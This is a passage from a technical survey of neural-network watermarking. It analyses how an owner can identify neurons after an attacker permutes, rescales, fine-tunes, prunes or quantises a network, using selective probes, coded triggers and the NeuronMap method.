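The formula gives only the number of combinations, and whether they include the useful ones depends on how the weights are arranged. Grivas and colleagues prove that three input dimensions are enough for each neuron in a layer of any size to fire alone, provided the weights follow a certain pattern. In a simplified version, each neuron has the weight vector (1, cos θ, sin θ), with the angles θ evenly spaced around a circle. The region of input space in which each neuron fires alone shrinks as the layer grows. With 512 neurons in this arrangement, an input of length 1.41 that barely silences the target's two neighbours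 produces a response of only about 0.00008 in the target, so a tiny change to the weights would make the probe fail.

Restricting the input can also remove a probe, as in the earlier example of H and K. If the three-neuron layer receives only the non-negative outputs of a ReLU layer, neuron 1 can at most tie with neuron 3, as it does at (1, 0). In general, when inputs can't be negative, a neuron has no winning input if some weighted average of its rivals' vectors and the zero vector is at least as large as its own vector in every entry.

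Dividing each response by the length of the neuron's weight vector breaks the tie. At (1, 0), neuron 1 still scores 1, while neuron 3 drops to 1/1.41 = 0.71. The division gives every weight vector a length of 1, and an average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. So unless two neurons' vectors point in the same direction, no neuron lies in the hull of the others, and each neuron's own weight vector works as its probe. This guarantee can fail when inputs must be non-negative, because a weight vector with negative entries is not an allowed input. For example, (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, but the second is larger in both entries, so it produces the larger response to every non-negative input.

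### How often neurons fall inside the hull

The closest measurements come from the output layers of language and translation models, where a token inside the hull can never be the model's top choice. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this limit for language models in *Stolen Probability* and reported thousands of such words in small models. They used an approximate detection method, which they tuned to classify at least 1,000 words per model as inside the hull, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such words are.

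Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) replaced the approximation with an exact test in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. For each token, they used a linear programme (an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints) to find the largest ball of inputs in which that token has the highest score. If no ball fits, the token can never have the highest score. The programme was too slow to run on whole vocabularies, so they first tried a faster search that starts with the token's own weight vector as the input. If another token scores higher, the search reflects the input across the plane on which the two tie. It repeats this until the target token has the highest score or the search reaches its step limit.

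Affected tokens appeared in none of 7 language models and in 13 of 143 translation models. In the language models checked in detail, including BERT and GPT-2, the shortcut needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so a token's own weight vector was usually already a winning input. Failures become much rarer as dimension increases. For 10,000 tokens with random weights, none are expected once each vector has more than about 30 entries.

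The same shortcut would work for hidden neurons if the owner adds the zero vector as a rival. For the earlier neurons H, with weights (2, 1), and K, with weights (3, 1), the shortcut starts at (2, 1), where K responds more strongly. The first reflection leads to (−2, 1), where H has the larger sum but both sums are negative. Two more reflections lead to (−0.4, 2.2), where H responds with 1.4 and K with 1. This point is a valid probe, though not the one with the largest margin.

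Rounding the weights (quantisation) can push a neuron into the hull. Pappalardo examined this in the output layers of language models. At full precision, every one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B's vocabulary could score highest for some input. At 8 bits per weight, between 160 and 284 of them no longer could, depending on the rounding scheme. GPT-2 lost no tokens at 4 bits but lost 175 at 3 bits in one scheme. In these cases, rounding had made the token's vector identical to another token's, and no probe can distinguish two identical neurons.

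These output layers are a harder test than most hidden layers because they have far more rivals than a layer of 512 neurons, and each extra rival can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. The tokens at risk were mostly rare ones with short weight vectors, which tend to lie near the middle of the hull. Short vectors in a hidden layer would be vulnerable for the same reason, and dividing responses by vector length would help there too.

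### How far the weights can move

A neuron that can fire alone may lose that ability after a tiny change to the network's weights. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove a condition that rules this out for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases. They consider activation patterns, the combinations of active and silent neurons that occur over whole regions of inputs. The set of patterns stays the same under every sufficiently small weight change exactly when every r of the layer's weight vectors are linearly independent, where r is the input dimension or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. Almost all weights meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't specify how small the change has to be.

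The earlier layer with A = (1, −1), B = (1, 2) and C = (−1, 1) fails the condition because A and C point in opposite directions. B fires alone only when the two inputs are equal and positive. If C changes to (−1, 1.01), no input makes B fire alone. But the old probe (1.58, 1.58) still identifies B easily, because B responds with 4.74 and C with only 0.016. Identifying a neuron therefore depends more on how far its response exceeds the others' than on whether the others are completely silent.

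Suppose every weight vector in a layer moves by a distance of at most δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no response to the probe x changes by more than δ‖x‖. In the worst case, the target loses that much and its strongest rival gains as much, so the margin m shrinks by 2δ‖x‖. The target still responds most strongly if

δ < m / (2‖x‖).

For neuron 3 and the probe (1, 1), the margin is 1 and the probe's length is 1.41, so the limit is 0.354. A change of exactly that size can produce a tie. If w₃ moves to (0.75, 0.75) and w₁ to (1.25, 0.25), both neurons respond with 1.5.

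The tolerance depends only on the ratio of the margin to the probe's length, because doubling the probe doubles both the margin and the effect of every weight change. A probe of length 100 with a margin of 10 tolerates a δ of 0.05, while one of length 2 with a margin of 1 tolerates 0.25. For an input of length 1, the target's sum can exceed its strongest rival's by at most the distance from w to the hull of the rivals, so no probe can guarantee a tolerance above half that distance. In the output layer of another language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Pappalardo describes a cluster of about 1,400 rows whose nearest neighbours are 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ apart. For these rows, no probe can guarantee a tolerance above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

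The worst-case bound is very pessimistic for random noise. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 2,304 weights moves the vector by about 48σ, but most of that movement is perpendicular to the probe and doesn't affect the response. The response itself changes by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖, however many weights there are. The difference between the target and one rival has a standard deviation of √2·σ‖x‖. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and the owner compares the sums before ReLU, adding up the risks from all N − 1 rivals gives

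probability of failure ≤ (N − 1) · Q( m / (√2·σ‖x‖) ).

For a layer of 512 neurons and a probe with m/‖x‖ = 1, the bound rises steeply with the noise:

| Noise σ | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.15 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | above 1, so uninformative |

If every neuron in the layer had a probe with this ratio, noise of σ = 0.2 would cause at most about 10 percent of identifications to fail on average. This bound assumes that every rival is as close to the target as the strongest one. An owner who has stored all the responses can get a tighter bound by using each rival's own gap. If one rival trails the target by 1 per unit of probe length and the other 510 trail by 3, the bound at the same noise level falls from about 10 percent to about 0.02 percent.

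These values of σ are absolute, whereas De Sousa Trias and colleagues measure noise by Ω, relative to the spread of the layer's weights. A layer with random weights gives a rough conversion. Suppose it has 512 neurons, each with 2,304 independent weights of spread s. If a neuron's own weight vector is its probe, the ratio m/‖x‖ is typically about 45s. The bound is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at Ω = 5 and 0.4 at Ω = 10. Trained neurons can resemble each other much more closely than random ones, so their margins may be smaller.

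Fine-tuning doesn't add independent noise, so the Gaussian bound doesn't apply to it. The worst-case bound does, but it may be far too strict. For example, if fine-tuning added the same vector to every weight vector, every sum would change equally and the margin between them would stay the same.

### Biases and deeper layers

A bias acts like an extra weight on an input that is always 1. A target outside the hull can still win, because a long enough probe makes the biases negligible. A target inside the hull may gain a winning input. Suppose there is one input, two rivals have weights 1 and −1, and the target has weight 0.2. Without biases, the target never has the largest sum. If the target has a bias of 1, it has the largest sum only for inputs between −0.83 and 1.25. As Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez point out, biases create bounded regions like this one, so the scale of the input now matters.

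Changes to the biases can also reduce the margin. If each bias moves by at most β, the target still responds most strongly when 2δ‖x‖ + 2β < m. For Gaussian noise of the same strength on weights and biases, √(‖x‖² + 1) replaces ‖x‖ in the bound. A longer probe reduces the relative effect of the bias changes, but lengthening it further doesn't help once that effect is negligible.

The conditions for a layer-input probe are the same at any depth, since the owner feeds the probe directly into the layer. A network-input probe also depends on what the earlier layers can produce. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives an example in which two first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and a second-layer neuron adds their responses and subtracts 1. The second-layer neuron can't fire while both first-layer neurons are silent, because its sum is then −1. Similarly, Pappalardo notes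 that a language model may never produce the internal state that would make a particular token score highest. A neuron can therefore have a layer-input probe but no network-input probe, though not the reverse.

A network-input probe also has to withstand changes to earlier layers, and the ball in the linear programme of Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez measures how much change it can tolerate. If the layer's own weights stay the same, the target keeps the largest sum as long as the incoming signal moves by less than the distance to the nearest plane where the target ties with a rival. For neuron 3 and an incoming signal of (1, 1), that distance is 1. When both the signal and the layer's weights change, the two effects add. Finkel and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, small enough changes leave the set of activation patterns intact in bias-free ReLU networks of any depth, but, as with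 a single layer, the result does not specify how small the changes must be.

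## Identifying a whole layer with shared inputs

With one selective probe per neuron, a layer of 512 neurons needs 512 inputs. An owner could use far fewer, in the extreme case just one, if each input helped to identify every neuron in the layer.

### One input that ranks every neuron

A ranking input gives each neuron in a layer a different response, so the owner can identify the neurons by sorting their responses. In the three-neuron layer with A = (1, −1), B = (1, 2) and C = (−1, 1), the input (0, 2.24) produces responses of 0, 4.47 and 2.24. The owner records the order from strongest to weakest (B, C, A) and later sorts the neurons of a reordered copy in the same way. The smallest gap between two responses is 2.24, the largest possible for an input of this length. This single input identifies all three neurons, but with a smaller margin than three selective probes of the same length,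 whose margins are between 3 and 4.74.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues tried a ranking input on the 512-neuron layer of their VGG-16. They computed an input that spread the neurons' responses as far apart as possible, and the smallest gap between any two was above one. They then trained the network for another half epoch, 1 percent of the original training time. When they sorted the responses again, the re-synchronisation success rate Ψ had dropped to 10 percent, or about 51 of the 512 neurons.

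A gap of one is small compared with the responses themselves. If 512 responses are all more than one apart, the largest exceeds the smallest by more than 511. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why this problem gets worse as a layer gets wider. No neuron's weighted sum can be larger in size than max‖w‖ · ‖x‖, where max‖w‖ is the length of the layer's longest weight vector. All N sums therefore lie in an interval of width 2 · max‖w‖ · ‖x‖. The N − 1 gaps between neighbouring sums have to fit into that interval, so

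smallest gap / ‖x‖ ≤ 2 · max‖w‖ / (N − 1).

If the owner ranks the responses after ReLU, the limit is half as large, because the responses can't be negative. For 512 neurons, the limit before ReLU is only 0.4 percent of the longest weight vector's length. A selective probe's margin doesn't have to shrink like this. If the weight vectors have equal length and are nearly perpendicular to each other, the margin can reach about ‖w‖ relative to the probe's length, more than 250 times the limit for a ranking input.

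With sorting, an error in one neuron's response can also misplace other neurons. Suppose five neurons respond with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and fine-tuning raises the first response to 5.5. The first neuron moves to last place and the others each move one place earlier, so Ψ is zero even though only one neuron changed. Matching each response to the nearest recorded value would misplace only that neuron.

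Small changes in the responses may be enough to reduce Ψ to 10 percent. In a rough calculation with 512 evenly spaced responses that each move by an independent Gaussian amount, Ψ falls to 10 percent when the standard deviation of the movement reaches about 3.7 times the gap between neighbouring responses. That is 0.7 percent of the distance between the smallest and largest response. The calculation only indicates the scale, because fine-tuning doesn't move responses independently and De Sousa Trias and colleagues don't report how evenly theirs were spaced.

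### A code for each neuron

Two neurons that respond almost equally to one input may respond very differently to another. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021) therefore uses a set of shared inputs, called triggers. Each trigger is an image that drives every neuron in the layer to one of a few fixed response levels. A neuron's levels over the whole set form its code.

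To choose the levels, Li and colleagues collect the responses of all the layer's neurons to the training images, sort them and split them into equal groups. The average of each group becomes a level. They settled on two groups, with averages of 0 and 2.5, and found that the distribution of responses hardly varied between the datasets, networks and layers they tried. In a convolutional layer, a neuron's response is the value at one fixed pixel of its map.

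The two levels stay 2.5 apart however many neurons the layer has. If an owner instead ranked 128 neurons between 0 and 2.5, the closest pair would be at most 0.02 apart.

Two triggers are enough for the layer containing A, B and C:

| Trigger | Response of A | Response of B | Response of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (−0.83, 1.67) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Writing 1 for the high level and 0 for the low one, A has the code 10, B has 11 and C has 01.

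Li and colleagues compute each trigger with the network's weights frozen, using the gradient methods that produce adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier). For trigger t, they minimise the loss

L₁ = Σₙ (yₙ(x) − cₙ,ₜ)²,

where yₙ(x) is neuron n's response to the image x, and cₙ,ₜ is the level that its code requires at position t. This loss is stricter than identification requires. If the code calls for 2.5, a response of 3.5 incurs the same penalty as one of 1.5, although both are closer to 2.5 than to 0 and the owner would read both correctly.

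A second loss prepares the triggers for changes to the network. Li and colleagues made six altered copies of the marked network, three by fine-tuning and three by pruning, and added up the penalty over the original and all the copies:

L₂ = Σⱼ Σₙ (yₙʲ(x) − cₙ,ₜ)², with j running from 0 (the original) to 6.

Each trigger now has to produce the right levels in seven networks at once. An owner could compute selective probes the same way, by adding up their scores over altered copies.

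To restore the order of a suspect network, the owner takes these steps:

1. Feed all the triggers into the network and record every neuron's response in the marked layer. As with network-input probes, permutations of earlier layers make no difference.
2. Replace each response with the nearer level. With levels of 0 and 2.5, the cut-off is 1.25.
3. Compare each neuron's resulting code with the list of original codes and assign the neuron to the position whose code differs in the fewest places.
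4. Put the neurons back in order and read the watermark.

If step 3 assigns two neurons to the same position, the owner can again look for the best one-to-one assignment. *AWA* (Акименков, Обыденков and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing activation maps instead of codes.

### Which codes a layer can produce

The weights limit the owner's choice of codes. In the earlier example with w₃ = w₁ + w₂, neuron 3 always responds with 5 when neurons 1 and 2 both respond with 2.5.

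If the layer's weight vectors are linearly independent, the owner can produce any combination of levels by feeding the input W⁺c directly into the layer, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse from the previous section and c is the list of required levels. A layer with more neurons than inputs is more restricted. For the first layer of VGG-16, Cover's formula implies that only about 10 percent of the 2⁶⁴ conceivable on/off patterns are achievable at a single position. Even for an achievable pattern, there may be no input that puts every active neuron at exactly 2.5. The triggers of Li and colleagues must also be images, which restricts them further.

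An attacker can also disturb the levels without changing the network's output, for example by multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by 0.4 and dividing the next layer's matching weights by 0.4. The neuron's high response then drops from 2.5 to 1, which is below the cut-off, so its whole code reads as zeros. Li and colleagues suggest normalising the weights before decoding or using fewer levels. Of these, only normalisation would help here, because they already use two levels, the minimum for a code.

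### How well the triggers worked

Li and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They marked the second and third layers, which have 64 and 128 neurons, and used 160 triggers.

They first shuffled the 128-neuron layer and compared their triggers with three kinds of unoptimised input. For each kind, they sorted the responses into two clusters and measured the distance between the clusters and the spread within them.

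| Inputs | Distance between clusters | Spread within clusters | Neurons placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training images | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0% |
| Random noise | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3% |
| Images from outside the dataset | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.3% |
| Triggers computed with L₁ | 2.5 | 0.1 | 98.4% |
| Triggers computed with L₂ | 2.5 | 0.2 | 97.2% |

The spread of 0.1 shows that the optimisation brought nearly all the responses close to their intended levels. A success rate of 98.4 percent is 126 of 128 neurons. Li and colleagues mention that about 2 percent of the neurons always output zero, which could account for the other two, since no set of input images can tell apart neurons that never respond.

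The results for the unoptimised inputs are hard to explain. Shuffling a layer doesn't change how any neuron responds to a given image, so each neuron should reproduce the code that the owner recorded for it. Decoding should fail only for neurons that share a code, and with 160 inputs, few neurons other than the silent ones should share one. Yet the success rates are barely above the 0.8 percent expected from guessing, and Li and colleagues describe no other change to the network in this test. *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2023), a follow-up, matched raw responses instead of codes. It recovered the order perfectly with training images and random inputs when the network was otherwise intact, and these inputs did better than optimised ones after fine-tuning or pruning. The table is therefore weak evidence that identifying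 shuffled neurons requires optimised triggers.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the restored order let them verify a watermark. They used Uchida's scheme and three others (Fan, Residual and MTLSign), and embedded each mark in both layers. The next table gives the percentage of 1,000 verification attempts that succeeded, averaged over the three image collections. Each cell gives the result for triggers computed with L₁, then the result for L₂. Without re-synchronisation, every verification failed.

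| Changes to the network | Uchida | Fan | Residual | MTLSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation alone | 95.7 / 95.5 | 95.1 / 95.1 | 98.3 / 98.0 | 99.1 / 98.6 |
| Fine-tuning and permutation | 69.4 / 90.3 | 74.3 / 75.2 | 82.7 / 87.4 | 79.9 / 87.9 |
| Pruning and permutation | 54.4 / 74.3 | 67.9 / 76.5 | 77.7 / 82.6 | 75.4 / 83.9 |

These results are probably for ResNet-18, which the original caption names before ResNet-50, but no label on the results confirms it.

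Including altered copies in the loss lowered the results by at most half a percentage point when permutation was the only change. With fine-tuning or pruning, it improved every result, but by widely varying amounts. After fine-tuning, Uchida's mark gained 20.9 points and Fan's only 0.9. Li and colleagues don't report how long they fine-tuned the attacked networks, how heavily they pruned them, or how closely these attacks resembled the six copies used to compute the triggers. The gain may be smaller against an attack that the owner didn't anticipate.

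The table also has no results for fine-tuning or pruning without permutation, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from misplaced neurons rather than damage to the watermark itself. In the *Hitchhiker's guide*, De Sousa Trias and colleagues found that Uchida's mark survived fine-tuning and pruning intact as long as the neurons stayed in order. This suggests that misplaced neurons caused much of the loss here, but that study used different networks and may have used different attacks.

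It's also unclear how many bits of a watermark had to be correct for Li and colleagues to count it as verified. According to the *Hitchhiker's guide*, they accepted any mark with fewer than 40 percent of its bits wrong, but the preprint of their paper doesn't mention this criterion. Under that rule, a successful verification would show that the mark was present, but the owner couldn't rely on reading the full message.

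### How many triggers a code needs

If the responses never changed, log₂ N triggers, rounded up, would be enough to identify N neurons, because T triggers with two response levels give 2ᵀ possible codes. That makes 7 triggers for 128 neurons and 9 for 512. But 128 neurons use all 128 codes of length 7, so a single response that crosses the cut-off turns one neuron's code into another's.

Correcting such flips requires longer codes that differ in more positions. If every two codes differ in at least d positions, choosing the nearest code always corrects up to (d − 1)/2 flips, rounded down. For A, B and C, a third trigger could extend the codes to 101, 110 and 011. Any two of these differ in two positions, so a single flip produces a code that belongs to no neuron. The owner can detect the error but can't correct it, because the damaged code may be equally close to two neurons' codes.

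A set of selective probes also gives each neuron a code, with 1 for its own probe and 0 for every other. Any two codes differ in only two positions, however large the layer is. If the owner rounded the responses to fixed levels, one flipped digit could make a neuron unidentifiable. For example, if the target's response to its own probe fell below the cut-off, its code would be all zeros, which is equally close to every neuron's code.

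Selective probes work because the owner picks the largest response instead of rounding, so the target can still be identified as long as it keeps a margin over the other neurons. If the target's response falls from 2.5 to 1.2 and the next largest is 0.5, rounding would miss the target, but picking the largest response still finds it.

| Method for 128 neurons | Number of inputs | Positions in which the closest two codes differ | Flips certain to be corrected after rounding |
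|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest binary code | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| One selective probe per neuron | 128 | 2 | 0 |
| 160 coded triggers | 160 | at most 80 | at most 39 |

With coded triggers, the owner could also skip the rounding and compare each neuron's 160 raw responses with the levels in each code. Two codes that differ by 2.5 in each of 80 positions are 2.5 × √80 = 22.4 apart. With selective probes of margin m, two neurons are √2 · m apart if each is silent for the other's probe, so m would have to be 15.8 to give the same protection against independent errors of equal size in every response. In practice, the errors aren't independent, because one altered weight affects a neuron's responses to many triggers. The errors also grow with the length of the input, which can differ between probes and triggers.

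For the two layers that Li and colleagues tested, one selective probe per neuron would require fewer inputs than the 160 triggers. Shared triggers save inputs only in layers with more than 160 neurons. Storage also depends on the size of each input, and the *Hitchhiker's guide* calculates that the 160 triggers contain more than twice as many numbers as the layer they protect has weights.

### Can the code correct 40 percent of its positions?

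Li and colleagues chose 160 triggers because, by their calculation, the code would then still identify each neuron with up to 40 percent of its positions flipped. They give the limit as 65 flips for 64 neurons and 64 flips for 128 neurons. With two levels, their formula becomes

N · [C(T, 1) + C(T, 2) + … + C(T, F)] ≤ 2ᵀ,

where F is the number of flips to correct and C(T, t) has the same meaning as in Cover's formula. The expression in brackets counts the damaged versions of one code with up to F flips. For the code to correct all these flips, no damaged version may belong to two neurons, so all of them together must fit among the 2ᵀ possible codes.

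This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because even with enough room in total, there may be no way to arrange the codes so that their damaged versions stay distinct. The following check comes from standard coding theory, not from the watermarking papers.

Correcting any 64 flips requires every two codes to differ in at least 129 of the 160 positions. This is impossible even with three neurons. Each position has only two levels, so at least two of the three codes agree there, and at most two of the three pairs differ. Over 160 positions, the three pairs have at most 320 differences in total, so at least one pair differs in no more than 106 positions.

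The Plotkin bound extends this argument to more codes. With 128 neurons, a position separates the most pairs when half the neurons have a 1 and half have a 0, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 differing pairs out of 8,128. Over 160 positions, pairs can differ in at most 80.6 positions on average, so the closest pair differs in at most 80. If 40 of those 80 positions flip, the damaged code is equally far from both neurons' codes. Codes of this length can therefore be certain to correct at most 39 flips, or 24 percent, far below the 64 that Li and colleagues give.

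The rows of a 160 × 160 Hadamard matrix reach this limit. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, so this one provides 160 codes that differ from each other in exactly 80 places. Adding the opposite of each row gives 320 codes without reducing the smallest difference, so the same 160 triggers could serve a layer of up to 320 neurons if its weights allow the required patterns. Li and colleagues say only that they used an error-correcting scheme to construct their codes, so it isn't clear how close they came to this limit.

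The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the flips fall where two codes differ, and randomly placed flips do less harm. With 128 codes from a Hadamard matrix and 56 random flips (35 percent of the positions), adding up the risks from all 127 rivals gives a probability of failure below 1 percent. At 64 flips, the upper bound rises to about 95 percent, which offers almost no assurance. A good code could therefore tolerate random damage to about a third of its positions. But flips caused by fine-tuning may follow a pattern, especially if a neuron's responses all weaken together.

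### Later criticism

In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias and colleagues say the trigger method seems ineffective, because its success rate never reached 100 percent and Li and colleagues tested it only on the first layers of a network. The *Hitchhiker's guide* adds that its success depends heavily on the experimental conditions. Neither paper reports a new test of the method.

Verification in the published results ranged from 54.4 to 99.1 percent depending on the watermark, the loss and the changes to the network, which supports the point about conditions. The shortfall from 100 percent is a weaker objection when permutation is the only change, because a few silent neurons may explain most of it. Selective probes that enter the network as images would have just as much trouble with silent neurons, but an owner could still tell these neurons apart by comparing weights.

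The larger gap in the evidence is that Li and colleagues' results, for 64 and 128 neurons near the input, don't show how the method would perform in later layers. Those layers often have 512 neurons or more, and each trigger has to bring all of them to the right levels at once. The trigger also passes through more layers before reaching them, and fine-tuning can alter every one of those layers.

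## How probes hold up under fine-tuning and other changes

De Sousa Trias and colleagues make only one claim about how well selective probes work after the network changes: "This approach shows its robustness to all the modifications". They mean the four changes described earlier, which are Gaussian noise, fine-tuning, quantisation and magnitude pruning. They don't say how strong the changes were, and they give no table, figure or Ψ value for the probes. Their result tables are all for a different method, which compares weights. They give a number for only one optimised input, the ranking input, whose Ψ fell to 10 percent after a little fine-tuning.

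Later work doesn't seem to fill the gap. The abstract in SAMOVAR's *Avis de soutenance de Monsieur Carl De Sousa Trias* (2025), the announcement of the first author's doctoral defence, lists the work on permutation among the thesis's contributions but doesn't mention probes. The claim is plausible, but for now only one sentence supports it. The algebra of a single layer gives some idea of when it should hold.

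### What each change does to the margin

All four changes replace a neuron's weight vector w with w + Δ. For a layer-input probe x, the gap between the target's weighted sum and that of rival j changes by (Δ − Δⱼ)·x, where Δⱼ is the change in the rival's weights. Only the part of Δ − Δⱼ that points along the probe therefore matters. The results below are calculated from this expression, not measured.

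Noise is the simplest case, and the tolerance bounds derived earlier cover it. In a random layer of 512 neurons, a probe should almost never fail at noise strength Ω = 5. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found that noise of this strength raised VGG-16's error on CIFAR-10 from 9.96 to 27.13 percent, so an attacker would badly damage the classifier's accuracy before confusing well-separated neurons. This argument doesn't hold for every network. The video compressor DVC needed 0.177 bits per pixel without noise and 0.182 at Ω = 10, so an attacker could add far more noise to it while barely raising its bit rate.

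Fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions. In ordinary gradient descent, each step adds to a neuron's weight vector some multiple of the inputs that the layer has just received. Over the whole of fine-tuning, Δ is therefore a weighted sum of ordinary layer inputs. A probe perpendicular to all of those inputs would produce the same responses afterwards. (Momentum doesn't alter this, and weight decay shrinks all the responses in a bias-free layer by the same proportion. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the gradient separately, do break the rule.)

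Suppose the layer with A = (1, −1), B = (1, 2) and C = (−1, 1) is fine-tuned only on inputs along (1, 1), and that this adds (0.3, 0.3) to A and subtracts the same from B. A's probe, (1.58, −1.58), is perpendicular to (1, 1), so its margin stays at 3.16. B's probe, (1.58, 1.58), is parallel to the training inputs. B's response to it falls from 4.74 to 3.79 and A's rises from 0 to 0.95, so the margin drops from 4.74 to 2.85.

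Real training inputs point in too many directions for a probe to avoid them all. But the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so they share a large component, and an owner could penalise overlap with that component when searching for probes. Nobody appears to have tried this.

Pruning removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to a neuron's response when the probe is the neuron's own weight vector. The table gives approximate responses, as a percentage of the target's response before pruning, in a random layer of 512 neurons with 2,304 weights each.

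| Weights pruned | Target's response | Strongest rival's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.3 |
| 50 percent | 93 | 6.1 |
| 90 percent | 44 | 4.2 |
| 99 percent | 8.4 | 1.8 |

The target neuron still ranks first after 99 percent pruning, but its margin has shrunk to about 7 percent of the original, so slight further damage could change that ranking. Some networks also stay accurate after such pruning. When De Sousa Trias and colleagues pruned 99 percent of one layer in ResNet-101, the network's error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose only from 22.63 to 25.98 percent. They attribute this to residual connections, which carry signals around the pruned layer.

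Probes that rely on cancellation to keep other neurons from responding are more fragile. C's probe is (−2, 1), and B's weighted sum for it is (−2)×1 + 1×2 = 0. If pruning removes B's smaller weight, B responds with 2 and the margin falls from 3 to 1.

Quantisation to steps of size q moves each weight by at most q/2, so the margin shrinks by at most q times the sum of the absolute values of the probe's entries. Rounding errors usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, much like noise with a standard deviation of q/√12. If the available levels span eight times the spread of the weights, 6 bits is roughly equivalent to Ω = 0.04 and 4 bits to Ω = 0.15. Both are mild disturbances for a well-separated neuron, although ResNet-50's error on ImageNet rose from 23.85 percent to 26.99 percent at 6 bits and 99.91 percent at 4 bits. The comparison with noise does not hold when a few very large weights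 stretch the scale, because most of the others then round to zero and similar neurons can become identical.

### Changes in earlier layers

Permuting the preceding layer sends the entries of a layer-input probe to the wrong weights, so the owner has to restore the layers in order. Mistakes in one layer carry over to the next, but they may have little effect. If the owner misplaces 10 percent of the previous layer's neurons, the target's response to its probe in the random layer above drops by about 10 percent, while the strongest rival's response stays near 6 percent of the target's original response. Most identifications should still succeed. Probes that depend on exact cancellation tolerate fewer such mistakes.

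Network-input probes avoid this problem, but every earlier layer can disturb them. If the signal reaching the layer changes from a to ã while neuron i's weights change from wᵢ to w̃ᵢ, the neuron's sum changes by

(w̃ᵢ − wᵢ)·a + w̃ᵢ·(ã − a).

The first term comes from the layer itself and the second from everything before it. In the layer with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), an image that produces the signal (1, 1) gives neuron 3 a margin of 1. If fine-tuning the earlier layers changes that signal to (1.3, 0.2), neuron 3 responds with 1.5 and neuron 1 with 1.3, so the margin falls to 0.2 even though the layer's own weights haven't changed.

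The disturbance grows faster when the layers' errors point in the same direction. If each of ten layers adds a 3 percent error and passes on earlier errors at the same relative size, the total is about 9 percent when the directions are random and 34 percent when they are all the same. An owner expecting heavy fine-tuning therefore has a reason to prefer layer-input probes, despite the extra work of restoring the layers in sequence.

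### Rescaled neurons

An attacker can also rescale a ReLU neuron and compensate in the next layer, as described earlier. This changes the neuron's response to every probe that excites it. The table shows the three-neuron layer again, with a last column for neuron 1 after an attacker triples its weights.

| Probe | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For neuron 1: (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
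| For neuron 2: (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| For neuron 3: (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the probe for neuron 3, the owner now picks neuron 1, because neuron 1's response is 3 and neuron 3's is 2. Comparing different neurons on one probe is only safe against rescaling if every neuron except the target outputs zero, since any multiple of zero is still zero. The best probes for A, B and C meet this condition.

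Comparing one neuron's responses across all the probes avoids the problem, because tripling multiplies the whole column by three and leaves its proportions unchanged. The proportions are also more useful than the largest entry. Neuron 1 responds equally to its own probe and to neuron 3's, both before and after the attack, so it can't be identified by its largest entry but can be identified by its proportions, 1 : 0 : 1.

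Rescaling the previous layer causes a separate problem for layer-input probes. If an attacker doubles the first neuron of the layer that feeds A, B and C, and halves the first weight of each to compensate, C's probe (−2, 1) has a margin of 1 instead of 3. The correct probe becomes (−4, 1), so the owner has to work out each layer's scale as well as its order before moving to the next.

Rescaling weights without compensating in the next layer can damage a network. When De Sousa Trias and colleagues did this, the network stopped detecting pedestrians in a street scene. The rescaling left the direction of each weight vector unchanged, so a method that ignores scale would still match the neurons perfectly and miss the tampering. The researchers propose also comparing the lengths of the weight vectors. That check alone would flag harmless rescaling too, where the next layer compensates, so an owner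 would need to look at the next layer to tell the two apart.

### NeuronMap

In their 2023 follow-up to the trigger method, Li and colleagues built NeuronMap, a defence against combined permutation and rescaling. They describe the attack by a matrix φ with one positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. This generalises the permutation matrix P, whose entries can only be 0 or 1. They argue that no other linear change to the neurons works on every ReLU layer. Multiplying by a negative number fails because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, and adding one neuron's sum to another's fails because the next layer can't always separate them. With activation functions that curve throughout, such as tanh, only permutations work.

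NeuronMap feeds T shared inputs into the first layer of both the original and the suspect network, so changes of order or scale in earlier layers have no effect. It stores the responses of the chosen layer as a table with one row per neuron and one column per input. If the attacker has done nothing else, the suspect's table is exactly φ times the original's, and ordinary matrix algebra recovers φ when there are enough inputs. After fine-tuning this no longer gives a valid φ, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

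1. Take the first neuron of the suspect network and its row of responses r.
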